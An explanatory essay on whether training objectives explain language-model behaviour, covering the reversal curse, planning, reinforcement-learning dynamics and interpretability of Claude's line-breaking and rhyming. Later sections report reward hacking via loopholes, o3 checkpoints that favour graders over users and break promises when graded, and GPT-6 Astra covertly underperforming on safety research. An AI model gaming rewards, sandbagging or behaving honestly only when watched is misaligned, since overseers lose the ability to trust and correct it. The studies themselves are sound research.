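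This failure is a problem for any account based only on text probability. Some of the models had trained only on these puzzles, so the task was about as common in their training text as it could be. Mamba, which has a different architecture from the transformer, failed in the same way. The forecast left out the course of learning, since a model that masters the easy words first may lose the guidance it needs for the hard one.

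The models in these experiments were small, and Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that other models might solve the puzzle, for example after practising path-finding step by step. They suspect that models have similar trouble writing stories, where a writer must plan the ending before the beginning, but they did not test this.

### Facts learned in one direction

The reversal curse, described earlier, lies somewhere between underdetermination and a failure to reach the ideal. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the problem in *The Reversal Curse*. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their main test, which used facts about invented celebrities so that models could not have learned the answers in earlier training. Some facts always appeared with the name first and others with the description first. When the researchers reversed the order, the models were no more likely to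 produce the correct name than a random word.

An ideal predictor of everything people write would be better at recalling facts in reverse, because people state the same facts in both orders. But the fine-tuning text stated each invented fact in only one order, so a model could fit it perfectly with or without learning the reverse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified model does not learn it. The model stores links from names to descriptions in one block of a table and the reverse links in another. Filling the reverse block would not make the training text any more likely, and training leads to a solution that leaves this block at zero, so the model gives the right name exactly the same score as every wrong one.

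Other groups have reduced the problem by changing the objective or the text. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%, and that a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used every training text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but names left intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They argue that adding more text wouldn't be enough, because most facts are rare and may never appear in both orders.

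None of this necessarily teaches a model that the two sentences state the same fact. When Coda-Forno and colleagues examined networks that had overcome the reversal curse, the networks seemed to store the two directions separately. Making models reverse everything wouldn't help either, because, as Jeon and colleagues point out, swapping the two halves of a true statement can make it false, as when "every poodle is a dog" becomes "every dog is a poodle".

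### Does predicting text require understanding it?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends. Text contains only the words, so in their view a system can't learn the relation from any amount of text.

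Bender and Koller imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. Then the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so Bender and Koller expect it to have nothing useful to say.

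Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, draws the opposite conclusion. In interviews in 2023, he argued that a system can predict the next word well only if it understands the reality that produced the text. His example is a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit. To predict the name, a reader must have followed the clues.

Both arguments need a premise that doesn't follow from the next-word prediction objective. Bender and Koller assume that text contains too little information about the world for a learner to work out what words refer to. Sutskever assumes that training comes close enough to ideal prediction for understanding to be useful, and that the model has no simpler way to predict that well.

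The detective novel shows how demanding Sutskever's premise is. With eight equally likely suspects, a model that can only guess has a loss of $\ln 8$, or about 2.1 nats, on the culprit's name. In a novel of 100,000 words, that adds only 0.00002 nats to the average loss per word. The model would reduce its total loss almost 50 times as much by lowering the loss on every word by 0.001 nats, perhaps by learning the author's punctuation habits. Solving crimes would be worth learning only if the same reasoning helped with a lot of other text, which it may well do.

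A lookup table would also satisfy the objective perfectly without understanding anything, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. No network could store such a table for all human writing, so its limited size forces it to find general rules, which supports Sutskever's argument. The same limit caused errors in the cipher experiments.

Bender and Koller's argument has held up badly where it can be tested. In an appendix, they gave GPT-2 the plea about the bear and a simple sum, and it did poorly on both. Current models handle such requests easily. A defender could answer that these models have also learned from human ratings, images and the results of running code, which go beyond the form of text, or that useful answers don't prove understanding. But if no behaviour could count as evidence of meaning, the argument can no longer be used to predict what models will do.

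### Do errors pile up?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, bases a different forecast on how models generate text. In lectures such as *Do large language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2024), he has argued that small errors must build up as a model writes one word after another. If each word has a chance $e$ of being wrong, the chance that an answer of $n$ words contains no errors is

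$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.01$, this gives 13% for 200 words and 0.004% for 1,000.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that a model gets one word in ten wrong on 10% of questions and makes no errors on the rest. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it answers 90% of questions perfectly, even if every answer is 1,000 words long.

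The formula also assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. Suppose a checker catches a share $c$ of wrong steps and the model tries each of those again until the checker accepts it. The chance of a correct result becomes

$$P(\text{correct}) = \left(\frac{1-e}{1-ce}\right)^n.$$

| Share of errors caught | Chance that all 1,000 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 36% |
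| 99% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% |

Bachmann and Nagarajan replied in 2024 that a program could check a model's output and go back whenever it found a mistake. With a perfect checker, the model needs only about 1,010 attempts to complete the 1,000 steps.

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs in which a computer checks every step. If a Lean proof were 17 million lines long, with one step per line and no way to correct mistakes, even a 50% chance of getting the whole proof right would require an error rate of about one in 25 million lines.

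But Lean rejects wrong steps, so a model could make many mistakes and still finish with a correct proof. The formula therefore sets no practical limit on systems that can check their work reliably. It may still be a useful warning for long tasks without a reliable checker, if errors are frequent and hard to notice.

Checking helps less with Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzle. A program could still try each first step and see which path reaches the goal, so their claim that no such program could rescue a model that never learned to plan is too strong for this puzzle. But the number of attempts would quickly become unmanageable in a task with many early choices that depend on one another.

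### Adding the data and the architecture

Defenders of the teleological approach can reply that these forecasts used too little information. For McCoy, Yao and colleagues, a full analysis would also consider the training text and the architecture. Perhaps it should include the training procedure too.

The reply is convincing for the path puzzle. Anyone who goes through the objective word by word, asking which words are easy to predict, can work out the shortcut in advance. This fuller analysis is also easy to test. It implies that reversing the answer should cure the failure, so if GPT-2 had still picked paths at random after the reversal, Bachmann and Nagarajan would have been wrong. Similarly, Li and colleagues use distances computed from the fine-tuning data and the original model to forecast which questions will bring out malicious answers.

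The reply doesn't work for the 100 copies of BERT. They had the same objective, data, architecture and pretrained network, but their scores on the swapped sentences ranged from 0% to 66%. At best, a full analysis could forecast the average and the spread. Researchers could test such a forecast by training many copies, but developers usually release only one version of a large model. If that model behaves oddly, outsiders can't tell whether other runs would have done the same.

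A full analysis also becomes harder to refute if its supporters choose the ingredients after seeing the result. They can attribute one failure to the data, the next to the architecture and a third to the order of the examples, much as the bluebird researchers appealed to a shortage of females. To avoid this, they would have to state beforehand which ingredients matter and what would happen if one of them changed. Including every ingredient would not solve the problem, because the only way to find out what the analysis predicted would be to train the model.

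## Which objective explains a model trained in several stages

Anyone who explains a model by its training objective has to say which objective they mean, because a deployed chatbot has usually had at least three: predicting text in pretraining, imitating chosen answers in fine-tuning, and earning reward in reinforcement learning.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with its users too often. It could have learned this in pretraining, if people in written conversations tend to go along with each other, in fine-tuning, if the people who wrote the example answers were very polite, or in reinforcement learning, if raters gave higher scores to answers they already believed. All three are plausible, so anyone who explains the behaviour by a training objective has to name the stage and predict how the chatbot would behave without it.

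### Comparing checkpoints and changing a stage

The simplest test is to measure the trait before and after each stage. According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI does this at a finer scale, tracking signs of misaligned behaviour from step to step during reinforcement learning. Outsiders can rarely do the same because they usually see only the finished model.

Such a comparison shows when a trait became common, but the later stage may only have brought out something that an earlier one put there. To find out, researchers have to change one stage and keep the others the same. Suppose a model writes 5% of its answers as computer code after pretraining and 95% after reinforcement learning. A second model, pretrained on text without any code and then given the same reinforcement learning, writes none at either point. Because reinforcement learning adds 90 percentage points in the first model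 and nothing in the second, the 95% can't be divided between the two stages, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height. Researchers can still ask how the result would change if one stage were different.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right but still improve some models. The experiment compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One came from the end of pretraining, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, and the other had trained on 5 billion more tokens in a follow-up stage called mid-training. Both then learned from the same answers with the same rewards, but the outcomes differed. The difference must therefore come from the starting models, although the extra training was only about 0.13% as long as pretraining.

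### What pretraining supplies and reinforcement learning amplifies

The OLMo result casts doubt on McCoy and colleagues' conjecture that pretraining shapes a model most because it is the longest stage. If such a short stretch of training can change what a model learns next, a stage's length is a poor measure of its influence. It is also becoming less certain that pretraining is the longest stage, since Soubki and colleagues note that developers are rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning.

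In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared models' pretraining loss with their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
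| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores well below o3, which had far more reinforcement learning. Kaplan concluded that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. If the conjecture is about how capable a model is, this counts against it. McCoy and colleagues were mainly interested in which questions a model gets wrong. Pretraining seems to have a more lasting influence on that, since o1 still did better on likely answers than on unlikely ones.

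In *Echo Chamber* (2025), Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues looked more closely at how the stages combine. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew everything in the training data. The pretraining text included mathematical documents and up to three sets of worked problems, each with its own recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 give solutions as code in two styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 gives them in ordinary language. During reinforcement learning, the models solved school-level word problems and received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the format.

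After pretraining on all three sets, a model with 150 million parameters mixed their formats. Within one pass through the reinforcement learning problems, it was writing almost everything in the TinyGSM format, and its accuracy improved most during this switch. The model had learned that format in pretraining, and reinforcement learning made it drop the others. In most runs, the model settled on the format in which it had been most accurate after pretraining, as we would expect from the reward.

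In one run, however, reinforcement learning favoured the less accurate format. Zhao and colleagues pretrained two models on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, one with four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 and the other with eight. The first began reinforcement learning with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and it switched to TinyGSM. The second began with a similar mixture and was also more accurate in the TinyGSM format, but it switched to OpenMathInstruct1 and its overall accuracy fell, so higher reward cannot explain the switch.

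The outcome also depended on model size. Models with a billion parameters tended to settle on ordinary language, while smaller ones trained on the same text settled on TinyGSM's code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger models were better at reaching right answers in ordinary language, while the smaller ones needed the simpler code format. If so, the same reward favoured different behaviour because the models had different abilities.

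### Why the starting point can decide the outcome

Geodesic, an AI safety research group, uses a simple model of reinforcement learning to show how an early lead can grow. The system chooses among several actions, where action $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ and earns reward $r_i$. Each probability depends on a parameter $\theta_i$, and training changes the parameters at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

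where $\bar r$ is the average reward at that moment. An action's parameter rises faster when the action does better than average, but also when the system chooses it more often. If two actions earn the same reward, the more common one therefore pulls ahead.

Suppose A and B both succeed and earn 1, while C fails and earns 0. Solving the equation from a start of 30%, 10% and 60% gives the following:

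| Stage of training | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 10% | 60% | 3 |
| Failures down to 10% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 8 |
| Failures down to 1% | 95% | 4% | 1% | 24 |

B ends up rarer than it was at the start, even though it always earns the highest possible reward. Someone who saw only the finished system might invent an advantage of A over B to explain this. In practice, training samples a limited number of actions at each step, so chance can give A an early lead even when A and B start out equally common.

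Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model's probability and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward in place of the likelihood. Two answers with equal reward keep their original ratio, so A and B would end up at 75% and 25% once the failures had disappeared. Zhao and colleagues' results shifted toward this prediction when they made the penalty ten times as strong. Their model still preferred the TinyGSM format but kept some answers in ordinary language, and its accuracy was about the same.

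Zhao and colleagues also pretrained a model only on worked problems from TinyGSM, so it had no other format to switch to. Reinforcement learning still improved its accuracy and also made its style more uniform. For instance, the model had used both single and double quotation marks around the notes in its programs, but settled on one kind during reinforcement learning. The choice doesn't affect a program's answer, so this change is plausibly a by-product of the training.

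### Can reinforcement learning add anything new?

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities easier to bring out. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracks a model's internal features through training. The changes were small, gradual and concentrated in later-layer features related to formatting. Directly adjusting those features recovered about 80% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. This leaves about 20% unexplained, and a small internal change can have a large effect on behaviour. The paper also cites opposing work, including a 2025 study in which Wen and colleagues argue that rewarding right answers encourages correct reasoning.

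Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure an ability. Zhao and colleagues gave their model 64 attempts at each problem. By the end of training, the number of problems it solved at least once had fallen slightly, although it was much more likely to be right on a single attempt. This suggests that training hadn't widened the range of problems it could solve. But a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 independent attempts ($1 - 0.95^{64}$). Raising the 5% to 95% would turn an unreliable tool into a useful one, but would hardly change its success rate over 64 attempts.

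Whether a behaviour is "new" also depends on how rare it was before. If a pretrained model does something once in a million attempts, pretraining has in a sense supplied the behaviour, but nobody would have predicted from this that it would become common. The later reward mostly explains the increase. When the behaviour is unwanted, people often want to understand why it increased during reinforcement learning.

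*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports a rise of this kind. Researchers placed models in four types of game, each with a loophole that let a model earn reward without doing what the designers intended. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. The reward explains this behaviour well, but it is much harder to tell whether the models were trying to get reward.

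### Earning reward and seeking it

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that people often confuse these two things. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters after an action $a$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The reward only determines how strongly, and in which direction, training changes the tendency to take that action. The model never has to receive $r$ as an input or represent it internally.

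A robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin may learn only to spot rubbish and carry it to the bin. If it never tampers with its own score during training, training never strengthens a tendency to do so. In one experiment, a program earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right. The reward explains why the program ran, even though the program wasn't seeking the reward or the coin.

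Turner's argument shows that training on reward doesn't automatically make a model seek reward. It doesn't rule out a model learning to do so, and Turner claimed only that this doesn't generally happen. A model that has read about reinforcement learning could work out what a grader wants and provide it, and training would strengthen this habit whenever it led to higher scores. Geodesic's equation applies here too. If thinking about how to help the user and thinking about how to please the grader lead the model to the same answers in training, the reward can't favour either, and the way of thinking that was more common at the start tends to prevail.

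Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a checkpoint from late in training had to give a random odd number, but the prompt also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

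Models don't always write down such reasoning, and they may distrust claims in a prompt. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. One copy of a model was trained on documents stating that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while the company's leadership prefers ordinary loops. A second copy was trained on documents with these preferences swapped. If the first copy then uses list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the "grader gap" is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. Exposure to list comprehensions alone can't produce this gap, because both copies were trained on documents about both styles.

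Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3, which included reinforcement learning for capabilities but no safety training. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users and developers. In comparisons that didn't involve a grader, the gap stayed close to zero, whereas the response to other authorities should also have grown if later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing the documents.

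The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded had much more influence on whether it kept its promise at the late checkpoint than at the early one. A model like this could behave honestly in every test where it expected honesty to be rewarded.

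The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. One was a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A gap above zero is therefore not unusual, and the change between checkpoints is more informative than the size of any one gap. The o3 result comes from a single run, so it shows that such training can increase reward-seeking, but not how often it does.

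The test also doesn't show why a model cares about the grader. Højmark and colleagues include both models that value approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that training could produce several similar motives about as plausibly as it could produce reward-seeking.

### Varied training and general strategies

If reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking only some of the time, a good theory should predict when. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during training. Like the Price equation, it describes these changes quantitatively, so that researchers can compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

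*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In each training environment, a model can learn a method that works only there, or it can learn to work out what the grader rewards. Practice at working out what the grader rewards may carry over to other environments. Suppose that 10,000 training updates are spread evenly over the environments and that each update gives practice at both approaches. Suppose also that practice at working out what the grader rewards counts for a tenth as much in every other environment.

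| Environments | Practice at each local method | Effective practice at reading the grader, per environment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,090 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,009 |

As variety increases, the local methods get almost no practice, while the general strategy keeps more than half of its practice. In the essay's simulations, enough variety could make reward-seeking win even when it was initially very rare. But the simulations assumed that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as other skills. They also assumed that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that is thinking about the grader, which the essay calls probably unrealistic.

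A reader of the essay pointed out that arithmetic also works in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The argument therefore supports general strategies as a group, and showing that reward-seeking would prevail over the others requires further evidence. The o3 experiment doesn't provide it, because all the checkpoints came from the same run. A direct test would train the same starting model in two runs with equal computing power, one with a few environments and the other with many, and measure the grader gap in both.

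### Worse work on safety research

Even a developer with access to every stage of training can fail to explain a trait. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra performed worse on some tasks when they were presented as safety research, often without telling the user. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the main result, that the model completed about 10% of the graded items when tasks were presented as safety research and about 16% when closely matched tasks were presented as capabilities research. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the gap grew from almost nothing to six percentage points during reinforcement learning. OpenAI suspected a grader that had sometimes favoured hidden underperformance and a fine-tuning dataset, but could not show that either was the cause.

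## Whether the objective explains anything without the mechanism

OpenAI chose every objective that shaped GPT-6 Astra and still couldn't find out why it did worse work on safety research. People who call a language model "just" a next-word predictor often overlook the difference between knowing how a company trained it and knowing what happens inside it.

### The missing step in "just a next-word predictor"

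Pretraining rewards a network for predicting the next word, and the finished model still produces text one word at a time. These facts alone don't support the conclusion some people draw, that the model can't be calculating, planning or reasoning. That conclusion follows only if shallow word statistics are enough to predict text well, and neither fact shows that they are.

A model could correctly continue the text "36 + 59 =" by storing the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, or by adding the digits and carrying. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku instead uses two paths through the network, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97 and the second gives a 5, only 95 is left. All three methods produce "95", so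 the loss is the same for each.

A network can change its method during training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to get new ones right. The objective stays the same throughout, so we can't infer from it which method the network is using.

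Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that a chatbot is more than a next-token predictor. They point out that a model could also be called just a number cruncher. People call it a predictor instead because training adjusted its numbers until they predicted words. But developers then train most models further, to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning a description of a chatbot should include those functions too. They compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its maker added colours and moulds. In their view, WD-40 is still only a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because the company never redeveloped it for that use.

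This argument is about what a chatbot is for. It doesn't apply to a model that has only been pretrained, which might also add numbers by an unexpected method.

Their second argument compares the slogan with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which holds that natural selection acts only on genes. Critics replied that genes work only as parts of whole genomes, and that an organism's development also depends on its surroundings. Grzankowski and colleagues think the slogan is mistaken in a similar way, because it describes how a model assembles a paragraph but leaves out the structure that makes the paragraph a sensible answer.

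One objection uses the example of two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Next-word prediction alone can't explain why the first can answer questions about pitchers but not about whisking eggs, but the training text can, without a look inside either model. The example is a good objection to the claim that next-word prediction alone explains a model's behaviour, but not to the approach of McCoy and colleagues, who include the text in their analysis.

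Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that calling an AI a next-token predictor confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, and according to a theory called predictive coding, brains learn by predicting what they will sense next. But people solving an equation aren't thinking about reproduction or their next sensation. Alexander compares AI companies to evolution, and next-word prediction to the brain's learning method. The mechanisms that this learning produces are a further level, which researchers have to study separately.

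The comparison shows that we can't infer from the training objective whether a model's internals are shallow or sophisticated. Alexander suggests that the inside of an AI probably looks like a world model, "the same as yours", but this claim also needs evidence from inside networks. Claude, for example, adds numbers using neither crude word statistics nor the method taught in schools.

### What it takes to understand a network

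*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that, at least for now, we understand a network best through its objective, learning rule and architecture. The code for a network that recognises objects can take fewer than 100 lines, but the trained network has millions of parameters. A player who follows three rules will never lose at noughts and crosses, although 255,168 games are possible. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. Much everyday knowledge is just as hard to reduce to a few rules. For example, no general principle implies that clowns often hold balloons.

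This argument is most convincing for a whole network, because a single skill may have a short description even if the network's knowledge as a whole does not. Lillicrap and Kording also accept that nobody can summarise the training data, so someone who understands the code still won't know which of the many patterns in the data a network has learned.

Ku and colleagues also start from the objective, but they point out that different species of bird flap and soar differently even though all birds are subject to the same aerodynamics.

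The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins connect task and mechanism more closely through their contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer possible solutions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) develops the principle further. For example, a network that only adds single digits could store all 100 answers. One that adds any two 20-digit numbers would have to store about $10^{40}$, so it needs a procedure, and that procedure has to handle carrying somehow. If predicting text is hard in this sense, different networks should develop similar internal mechanisms.

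Other philosophers and researchers want explanations that describe the internals directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions. An explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and make testable predictions. Its intermediate steps must match the model's, and so must its outputs. Explanations by training objective can make testable predictions, but they don't trace the steps inside the network. This makes them a different kind of explanation rather than a failed one, because the four conditions define mechanistic interpretability.

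A network may hold information without using it, a problem that came up with BERT's verbs. Millière and Buckner (2024) illustrate this with a pond in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. If you throw blocks shaped like the letters of a word into a pond, someone with good instruments might be able to read the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with it. To show that a part of the network matters, researchers have to change that part, keep everything else fixed and see whether the output changes.

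Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, quotes a motto from this tradition, "explaining why by explaining how". The motto suits the question of why a model wrote a particular word, but it is less suited to the question of why the model has the relevant circuit at all, which its training explains.

### How Claude decides where to break a line

Researchers can explain line breaking by the training objective or by the mechanism. Many emails, court rulings and computer programs have lines of limited width, so models see a lot of such text in training. A line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published by Anthropic in 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where the lines end.

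In one prompt, lines have at most 50 characters, and the last line has reached 42, ending with "also called". Adding "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so Claude would have to start a new line first. A person can see how much room is left, but Claude receives only a list of tokens, with no information about their lengths.

The objective explains why the skill exists. Suppose one token in ten is a line break and a model knows nothing else about where the breaks fall. Its average loss from this uncertainty is

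$$-0.1 \ln 0.1 - 0.9 \ln 0.9 \approx 0.325 \text{ nats per token.}$$

A model that counts characters can avoid most of this loss, which reduces its total loss thousands of times as much as naming the culprit in the detective novel would. It is therefore unsurprising that even a language model with 70 million parameters learned to predict such line breaks.

Inferring the network's method from the objective is much harder. Gurnee and colleagues first looked for quantities they expected the network to track, such as a single number for the position in the line, and made little progress. They succeeded only after using a technique that finds features without the researchers specifying them in advance.

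The network represents the character count as a position on a curve that twists through about six dimensions. A separate dimension for each count up to 150 would take up too much room, and neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart on a straight line. The network represents the width of the earlier lines on a similar curve. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that look up information from earlier tokens, rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other when the count is slightly below the width. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the network combines several heads with different offsets. It then compares the remaining space with the length of the word it predicts next.

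Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. When they erased the dimensions that hold the count, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the count with that of a shorter or longer line, they could change whether Claude predicted a break.

Next-word prediction does not require a twisted curve in six dimensions. Tracing the whole circuit would show that it counts characters, but not that it exists because of emails and court rulings in the training text. The two kinds of explanation can still help each other. Gurnee and colleagues explain one part of the network by its purpose when they describe the curve as a good compromise between saving dimensions and keeping counts distinct. After finding one of the rotating heads, they correctly predicted that there would have to be more.

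*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar curve in Llama 3.1, which a different company trained. The contravariance principle would lead us to expect this similarity. But both models are transformers, so it could also come from their architecture.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Anthropic's researchers also studied how Claude completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The network already represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, although the researchers had expected it to write word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed that representation, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added one for "green", the line ended in "green", which made sense but no longer rhymed. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding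 a chosen word in this way made Claude end the line with it 70% of the time.

A model can look ahead even though it predicts one word at a time, because the objective only scores each word's probability and doesn't limit what the network may compute first. Looking ahead can improve that probability. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* uses the question of what you call someone who studies the stars. To choose "An" over "A", a model has to anticipate "astronomer". If it gives "astronomer" a probability of 90% and so gives "An" at least 90%, its loss on "An" is at most 0.11 nats. A model that gave "An" only 15%, because "A" is more common, would have a loss of 1.9 nats.

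Poems work in a similar way, because human poets choose the words in the middle of a line to lead up to its rhyme. A second reason is that later positions in a transformer can use what the network computed at earlier ones, so the loss on the final word also adjusts those earlier computations. Training can therefore favour preparing a rhyme several words before the network needs it.

The objective allows planning but doesn't guarantee it. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models were also trained on next-word prediction but never learned to plan a path. The evidence on planning rhymes is mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes planning circuits in other language models that resemble those in Claude. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read information about the coming rhyme from the networks of three model families, but their interventions showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. According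 to *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

These results count against a strong version of the contravariance principle, at least for rhyming. Models trained on the same objective can write rhymes by different methods. The method a network learns also depends on how training proceeds. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a mathematical theory of that process. They compare this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. But they want the theory to predict mostly broad statistics of training, so it may not predict whether a particular model plans its rhymes.

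### Predicting failures

McCoy and colleagues used the objective to predict that GPT-4 would count 30 letters more accurately than 29. They didn't need access to its parameters, and they could apply the same reasoning to models from other companies. Finding a circuit is usually harder, and the result may apply to only one model, but it can reveal failures that the objective wouldn't suggest.

Gurnee and colleagues found such a failure by checking what else Claude's counting heads respond to. In records of changes to computer code, the heads also attend to the string "@@", which can mark a new place to start counting. The researchers inserted "@@" into the prompt about aluminium, where it had no meaning, and kept the line the same length. The heads attended to it, and the insertion disrupted the prediction of a line break. The researchers also tried 180 other pairs of characters. Most had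 a moderate effect and usually left a line break as the most likely prediction, but a few, mostly related to code, were much more disruptive. The training text helps explain this failure once it is known, but few people would have thought to try "@@" without studying the heads.

Knowing the mechanism can also add to what the objective predicts about false answers. Kalai and colleagues' bound concerns facts that appear only once in training. Anthropic found that Claude has a circuit that makes it decline to answer by default, and that a feature for familiar names switches this circuit off. When a name is familiar but Claude knows nothing else about the person, the feature can still switch the circuit off, and Claude then invents an answer. The researchers deliberately produced the same error by activating features for known answers, which made Claude assert that Michael Batkin, a name it didn't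 know, plays chess.

Researchers could test this by asking a model for equally rare facts about people with familiar and unfamiliar names. The singleton rate gives no reason to expect a difference between the two groups, but the circuit should make false answers more common for familiar names.

### Repairing a model and ruling out rivals

Todd and colleagues tested whether a mechanistic explanation can guide a repair. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B on line breaks and on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Earlier research had shown that the model answers such questions by ordinary addition, using internal patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, although months repeat every 12.

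They fine-tuned one copy of the model on correct answers, as usual. They rewarded another copy only for making an internal pattern tidier (evenly spaced points on circles for months, and a regular helix for character counts) and never scored its answers. They also copied just the improved pattern into the original model.

| Version of the model | Month questions answered correctly | Average line-break error (characters) |
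|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% | 13.5 |
| Trained on correct answers | 71.9% | 4.6 |
| Trained only on the internal pattern | 73.3% | 7.3 |
| Original with the improved pattern copied in | 37.3% | 12.9 |

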